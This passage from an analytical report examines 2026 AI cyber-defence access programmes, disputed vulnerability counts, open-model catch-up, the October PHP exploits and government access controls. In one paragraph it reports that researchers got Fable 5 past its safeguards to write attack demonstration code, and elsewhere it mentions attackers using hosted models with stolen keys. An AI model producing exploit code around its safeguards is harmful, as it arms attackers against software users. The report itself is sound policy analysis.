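Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard that found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. These small teams also receive many poor AI-generated reports from other people. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, hears the same complaint from security teams at commercial software suppliers.

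VulnCheck's Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, is the most detailed critic of Anthropic's numbers. Nearly five months into Glasswing, Garrity compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, and found several problems:

- The dashboard gave 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202.
- Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings and marked two as duplicates, which together outnumbered the fixes in the ledger.
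- Claude had rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, among those that maintainers had also rated. The maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.
- In 18 cases the project had already patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

According to Anthropic's explanatory page, a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily a false alarm, because editing a finding's details can create a new entry and withdraw the old one. But the page also supports Garrity's complaint about record-keeping: in November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings duplicated others. The difference in severity ratings remains, and it matters because an overloaded maintainer needs to know which reports to read first.

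Some of the 18 flaws that projects had already patched probably disappeared through unrelated code changes, but other researchers may have found the rest independently. If so, attackers could find them too, and defenders lose part of their head start while a report waits in a queue.

### Whether defenders needed a restricted model

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined serious flaws that 21 large organisations had publicly recorded. The monthly number of these flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI warns that the increase may partly reflect companies spending more money on finding flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

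The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools when they tried Mythos Preview. It reported five flaws, but only one was real, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than earlier tools. However, curl is only one project, and it had been audited unusually heavily, so there may have been few flaws left to find.

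The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies, one by the security company AISLE, in which small open models reproduced most of the analyses Anthropic had showcased. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, objects that AISLE gave the models short pieces of code and hints. Most of the models then recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one recognised a flaw in OpenBSD. AISLE's Stanislav Fort answered that the company's own system matches Mythos at finding previously unknown flaws in real software.

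The objection to the small-model test is sound, because finding the right few lines among millions is most of the work. Fort's answer is about a complete system, which AISLE sells, rather than a small model by itself. His answer still suggests that good software around a public model can make up for some of the difference.

According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in building exploits, where it was about seven months ahead of the trend. This helps defenders indirectly, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and so reduces false alarms. The advantage in building exploits also means that restricting access to the model did more to keep attackers from exploiting flaws than to help defenders find them.

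### How long the lead lasted

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks and a seven-month-old one on long attacks against simulated networks.

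Open-weight models then began to match Mythos Preview. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed The Last Ones, the simulated network that Mythos Preview had been the first to solve, in one of ten attempts. But it was still far behind the best closed models, reaching step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for them. On a test of building exploits for the Chrome browser, K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20.

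GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview, with nearly as many successes in Anthropic's exploit tests. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers it the first open model to reach that level. Lambert's account implies that its weights were out by about the beginning of September, roughly five months after Glasswing started. In June Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have such models in 6 to 12 months, so at least one arrived sooner.

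Under the patching model, a 150-day lead is long enough to fix 81% of flaws if fixes take 90 days on average, but only about 37% if they take 330 days, as the dashboard suggests for open-source projects. The companies in Glasswing that fix their own code probably did considerably better, but they haven't published the figures needed to check.

Open models still lag behind frontier models in some areas. When the security firm Hacktron tried to adapt an exploit for flaws in the programming language PHP to a new target, frontier models succeeded in hours and the open models it tested failed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows that frontier models have also improved since April. Defenders with access to the newest models therefore have a new lead, but it covers different capabilities and they have to search their code again.

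### Attacks in October 2026

No published count shows that attacks have fallen since the programmes began. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that several severe flaws became public within about a week in October, and that security staff began calling the month "Black October".

The two most serious flaws were in PHP, which runs on around 70% of websites. The security firm Calif found them with OpenAI's models as part of Patch the Planet, and Google's Wiz found them with its own models. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that an attack using flaws like these was possible but hadn't managed to build one. Both firms reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which began preparing a fix.

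Details of the attack leaked before the patch was ready. Cloudflare's chief executive said attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions. Volunteers did much of the patching, and the first release on 21 October didn't cover older versions of PHP. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before their public disclosure, and doesn't know how the attacker learned the details.

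Successful attacks were much rarer than attempts, because each target needs its own version of the exploit. But intruders compromised 24 firewalls in four countries (Corvin, 2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*). Hacktron says investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

In this case defenders used advanced models to find the flaws, as the argument predicts, but lost most of their lead when the details leaked. The leak doesn't show that they should have left the flaws alone. The attempt on 17 October could mean that an attacker had found the flaws independently, and without the defenders' work there would have been no patch.

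Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, since little had changed after GLM-5.3 came out. On 30 October Lambert largely stood by this but was "nervous about it", and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the disruption ahead. The lack of a disaster in September could mean either that the restrictions were unnecessary or that they worked, because defenders used the five months to fix the flaws that would have done the most damage.

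A useful test would compare attacks on software that Glasswing partners had checked with attacks on similar software they hadn't. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Attack totals for the whole internet can't show whether early access reduced attacks, because attackers' models improved over the same months.

### Results on catching intruders

Almost all of these results concern software flaws, although the second premise also includes finding intruders. The main published example comes from a bank taking part in Glasswing, where Mythos Preview helped detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic doesn't say what the model examined or whether the bank's existing checks would have stopped the payment.

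In August Anthropic said that partners' products built on its Opus models were helping security teams triage alerts and identify threats faster, but it gave no figures. Research also offers few measurements of defence. Of the roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI combined to assess Mythos Preview, only CTI-REALM, which tests how well models write detection rules, explicitly measures defence.

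Flaws are easier to count than improvements in detection, because each flaw gets a database entry and eventually a patch. To measure detection, a programme could compare how long intruders went unnoticed, and how many false alarms a team investigated, in the months before and after the team gained access. Intrusions are rare at any one company, so the programme would need to pool results from many members. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such figures.

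## Who decides on access and who goes without

Trusted-access programmes give a head start only to the organisations they admit, and in April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about how many to admit and who should choose them. Their programmes have since become much more alike. The US government now takes part in some decisions about access, and many of the smallest defenders still lack the staff to use the models.

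### Narrow and broad access in spring 2026

Anthropic started Project Glasswing with about 50 partners and added about 150 more in June. It looked for organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, but before widening access that far, it wanted safeguards that could stop attackers without stopping defenders.

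In its April action plan, OpenAI rejected both releasing the models without restriction and confining them to a few selected organisations. Criminals could already use weaker models, so OpenAI thought it best to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin, an OpenAI security researcher, as saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* reports that Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company shouldn't be the only one deciding who gets its tools.

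OpenAI restricted access more than these statements suggest. It first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Its plan also gave priority to the financial sector and to companies whose work protects thousands or millions of other users. OpenAI was therefore also choosing who got access, though from a larger group.

The two companies were also talking about different models. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a more permissive version of a model the public already had, while Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at building exploits. OpenAI's willingness to share GPT-5.4-Cyber doesn't show that it would have shared Mythos Preview as widely. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reserved advanced security work for a small group of testers, much as Anthropic had done in April.

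The main drawback of broad access is a higher chance that an attacker gets in through an approved organisation. If each organisation had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting this happen, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 18% with 200 organisations and about 86% with 2,000. The rate is invented, but a developer that approves thousands of organisations should plan for a leak. It could give most of them a less dangerous tier and monitor them more closely. Justin Beals, founder of the security startup Strike Graph, is quoted in SiliconANGLE warning that approved organisations become valuable targets. He wants continuous checks on their security that outsiders can verify.

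In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that developers should make cyber capabilities widely available in hosted models and watch for abuse, because defenders outnumber attackers and can check software before releasing it. Saxe also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on hosted models, where a provider can detect and block them.

That last point is only partly right, because the attackers in Anthropic's misuse reports did use hosted models, some of them for weeks with stolen keys. Saxe's argument works better for abilities that open-weight models already have.

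### How the companies moved closer

By October, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a broad access tier for defensive work and a narrow one for simulated attacks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face signed OpenAI's open letter from late August, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*.

Anthropic and OpenAI have reversed positions on individual researchers' access to newer models. With Anthropic's Defense Access, an individual researcher can use a Mythos model with looser cyber safeguards, and that model is newer than the one Anthropic once limited to 50 partners. With OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, the same researcher can use the company's newest models only with standard safeguards.

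Both companies also accept that restrictions are not enough. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* reports similar advice from experts at the US National Academies, who expect AI to favour attackers in the near term. They think restricted access may give defenders time, but long-term security depends more on building systems that can withstand attacks as the capabilities spread.

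### The US government's part

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft in May allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

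The wait can use up part of the defenders' lead. In the earlier patching model, defenders with a 150-day lead fix 81% of flaws if the average fix takes 90 days. If everyone outside the government has to wait 30 days, they fix about 74%, and with a 90-day wait they fix about 49%. The calculation assumes that the wait doesn't change when attackers catch up, and it leaves out anything that government agencies fix during the wait.

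On the evening of 12 June, ten days after the order, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American defenders. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

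The reported problem was with Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Glasswing partners still lost access to Mythos 5, although they were already allowed to use it for such work. They presumably kept Mythos Preview, since the directive didn't affect Anthropic's other models.

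The government restored some defenders' access before others'. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a Commerce Department letter quoted in Fortune (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a report that more than 100 US institutions were included. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but Anthropic was still discussing access for its foreign Glasswing partners at the time. An approved defender could therefore lose a model because of a problem with someone else's version, and how soon it regained access could depend on its country.

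Anthropic and OpenAI both accept some government role in these decisions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls for a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Baker said in April that OpenAI would take guidance from the White House.

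Anthropic now reviews new applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government, but doesn't say which agency takes part, what it looks for or whether it can veto an applicant. Government reviewers may know about threats that a company can't see, and they can help confirm who is responsible for a power grid. But a German electricity company that wants access to test its own network would also have to go through this review. Existing Glasswing members didn't need a new review for the models they already had, which gives an advantage to the organisations Anthropic chose in the spring.

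### Foreign governments, armies and police

The known foreign access has gone mainly to US allies. In April OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) so that it could vet them for access, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI says in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it has since given access to NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure.

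Anthropic has published less about its foreign partners. It didn't name the organisations it added in June, which were based in more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA were among those that received Mythos Preview.

NATO has processed up to 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in a month with OpenAI's models, counting both what the models read and what they wrote. That is heavy use, but an agent may read the same text many times, so the total doesn't measure how much of NATO's network the models have checked. The evidence from Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, is more concrete. It used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and confirmed that the maker's fixes prevented attacks it had observed. Giving one Polish agency access can therefore protect router owners in other countries, if they install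 the fixes.

Military and police customers are a harder case because some of them break into other people's systems as well as defending their own. Anthropic is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers because it sees a higher risk that they will pass on the capabilities or use them for other purposes. OpenAI is more welcoming, and the 2,000 organisations and workspaces it had approved by September included defence and law enforcement organisations, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

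Anthropic's caution is not a ban. Axios reported in April that the US National Security Agency was testing Mythos, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards. The policy may be more of a problem for small contractors. A firm that protects police computers could find that its customer list counts against it, even if it does only defensive work.

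### Small operators, volunteers and excluded firms

Small organisations may qualify for access but still be unable to use it. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defences. A town's water utility might have one person who maintains its computers and also does several other jobs. If a model finds 40 weaknesses, that person has to check each one, and a careless fix could interrupt the water supply.

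OpenAI's April plan proposed reaching organisations such as small hospitals through intermediaries, including security companies that monitor customers' networks. One trained team at such a company could serve 100 small hospitals. But the hospitals would depend on the company's prices and security, and an intruder who broke into it might reach all of them. The intermediary therefore needs stricter checks than a single hospital would.

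Volunteer maintainers who apply to Anthropic as individuals can't get Red Team Access, so they may have less help testing a reported exploit than the company that found it. Maintainers already overloaded with reports would benefit more from a model that checks reports and prepares fixes than from one that finds more flaws.

More staff or money wouldn't help firms in some countries get access. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone will divert the capabilities, and whether a government could compel access. It doesn't list excluded countries in its explanation of these rules, but a company in China would probably find the rules hard to satisfy, however honest its employees were.

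Excluding such a company makes it harder for a hostile government to get the model, but customers in other countries may run the company's software and be exposed to any flaws the company misses. The company can still use open-weight models. Since GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in exploit tests, exclusion may leave the company several months behind the frontier rather than without a capable model.

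### Credits, training and take-up

Developers have tried to reduce the cost for defenders. OpenAI promised $10 million in API credits when it opened its pilot in February, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits when it launched Glasswing. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training, technical support and partnerships.

OpenAI wants recipients to use the $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027. It is starting in the United States and giving priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, charities, open-source maintainers and others with limited security resources. In September, it planned to extend the offer to partner countries within weeks.

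Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) points out that OpenAI is offering access, not cash. A utility can't use it to hire an engineer or replace an old pump controller. If 10,000 organisations shared the full amount equally, each would get $100,000 worth of access, probably more than many small utilities could use without extra staff. In practice, a few organisations with large codebases could use up much of the total. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how much of the normal price the subsidy covers or whether it is capped per organisation.

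OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much of the $1 billion organisations have used, although three of the offer's six months have passed. The figure of 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces dates from the day of the announcement, so it can't measure the response to the offer, and OpenAI didn't break it down by organisation size. That week, OpenAI held a meeting for utilities that together serve more than half of the US population. A group serving that many people probably included many large utilities, so attendance is weak evidence that the smallest ones are taking part.

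There is some evidence that water utilities have used these programmes. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. OpenAI says teams used this support to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm fixes while the water systems kept running. It doesn't say how many utilities took part or how much credit they used.

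A new pilot may help more with the shortage of staff. OpenAI is working with MS-ISAC, through which US state and local governments share threat information, to train an initial group of public-sector and water system defenders. The group will get hands-on help checking findings and coordinating repairs. MS-ISAC serves thousands of public bodies, so the pilot could eventually reach many more defenders. Its results would be most useful if they included the number of fixes each organisation completed as well as the number of people trained.

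Some critics would spend public money on basic protections first. CPO Magazine quotes one who wants to know that funding has covered measures such as removing industrial controllers from the public internet, securing remote access and keeping backups. These help against any attacker, with or without AI. A model could help a utility find an exposed controller, but someone would still have to disconnect it without stopping the pumps it runs.

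### Whether selection favours large companies

Choosing partners by how many people they protect favours large companies. Access can also give security vendors a commercial advantage, because they can build products that unapproved competitors can't match. In September, OpenAI's partners announced more than 35 products and services based on Daybreak models. A startup still waiting for approval would have to compete with them using a model that refuses more of its requests.

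When a programme has only a few places, a software maker is a better choice than a single hospital that uses its software. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same program for patient records. If the program's maker gets the model and uses it to find and fix a flaw, every hospital can install the patch. A single hospital given the model may not even have the code to examine.

Giving large software suppliers access first doesn't address weaknesses specific to one hospital, such as an exposed server or a shared administrator password. It also relies on hospitals installing the suppliers' patches, which may take longest at those with the fewest staff. It is a reasonable way to start, but it can't replace help for the organisations that run the software.

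Supporters of selection can also argue that large companies are better able to protect their access because they have managed devices and staff to investigate alerts. This is plausible, but large companies also have more employees and contractors who could leak that access. The known leak of Mythos Preview involved a contractor to Anthropic itself, so size and expertise do not guarantee that access stays secure.

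The objection about competition is harder to answer, especially for OpenAI. It has not published its standard for Red, so it is difficult to tell whether it treats competitors equally. Both companies could make their decisions easier to judge by publishing how many applications they approve and reject, broken down by organisation size, type of work and country.

### Proposals that could change the decisions

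OpenAI published a blueprint for cyber defenders on 21 October. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require AI developers, companies that host models, businesses that build on them, and users to secure the systems they control. It also calls on governments to help modernise cyber defences and strengthen public institutions.

A law that covers hosting companies could affect access to open-weight models. A company that rents out an open-weight model isn't bound by Anthropic's or OpenAI's approval rules, but the law could require it to secure its service and perhaps to watch for misuse. The law would have much less effect on someone who runs the model privately.

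In June OpenAI had also proposed a national framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, that would strengthen CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. A stronger CAISI might be able to settle a dispute like the one over Fable 5 before defenders lost access. But testing a model is different from deciding whether a particular hospital or security firm should be allowed to use it.

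The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill in Congress, would have NIST set up a roundtable of companies and infrastructure operators to write voluntary standards for using AI in cyber defence, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. AI businesses with headquarters or parent companies in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba couldn't take part as industry stakeholders. The bill wouldn't change who grants access. It was introduced on 22 October and then went to a House committee.

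NIST would have 180 days to start this work and a year after setting up the roundtable to publish the standards. The standards could arrive about 18 months after the bill became law, long after the period for OpenAI's $1 billion ended. The June executive order could help small defenders sooner. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* reports that the order also promotes defensive AI for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, though these organisations will still need people to install the fixes.
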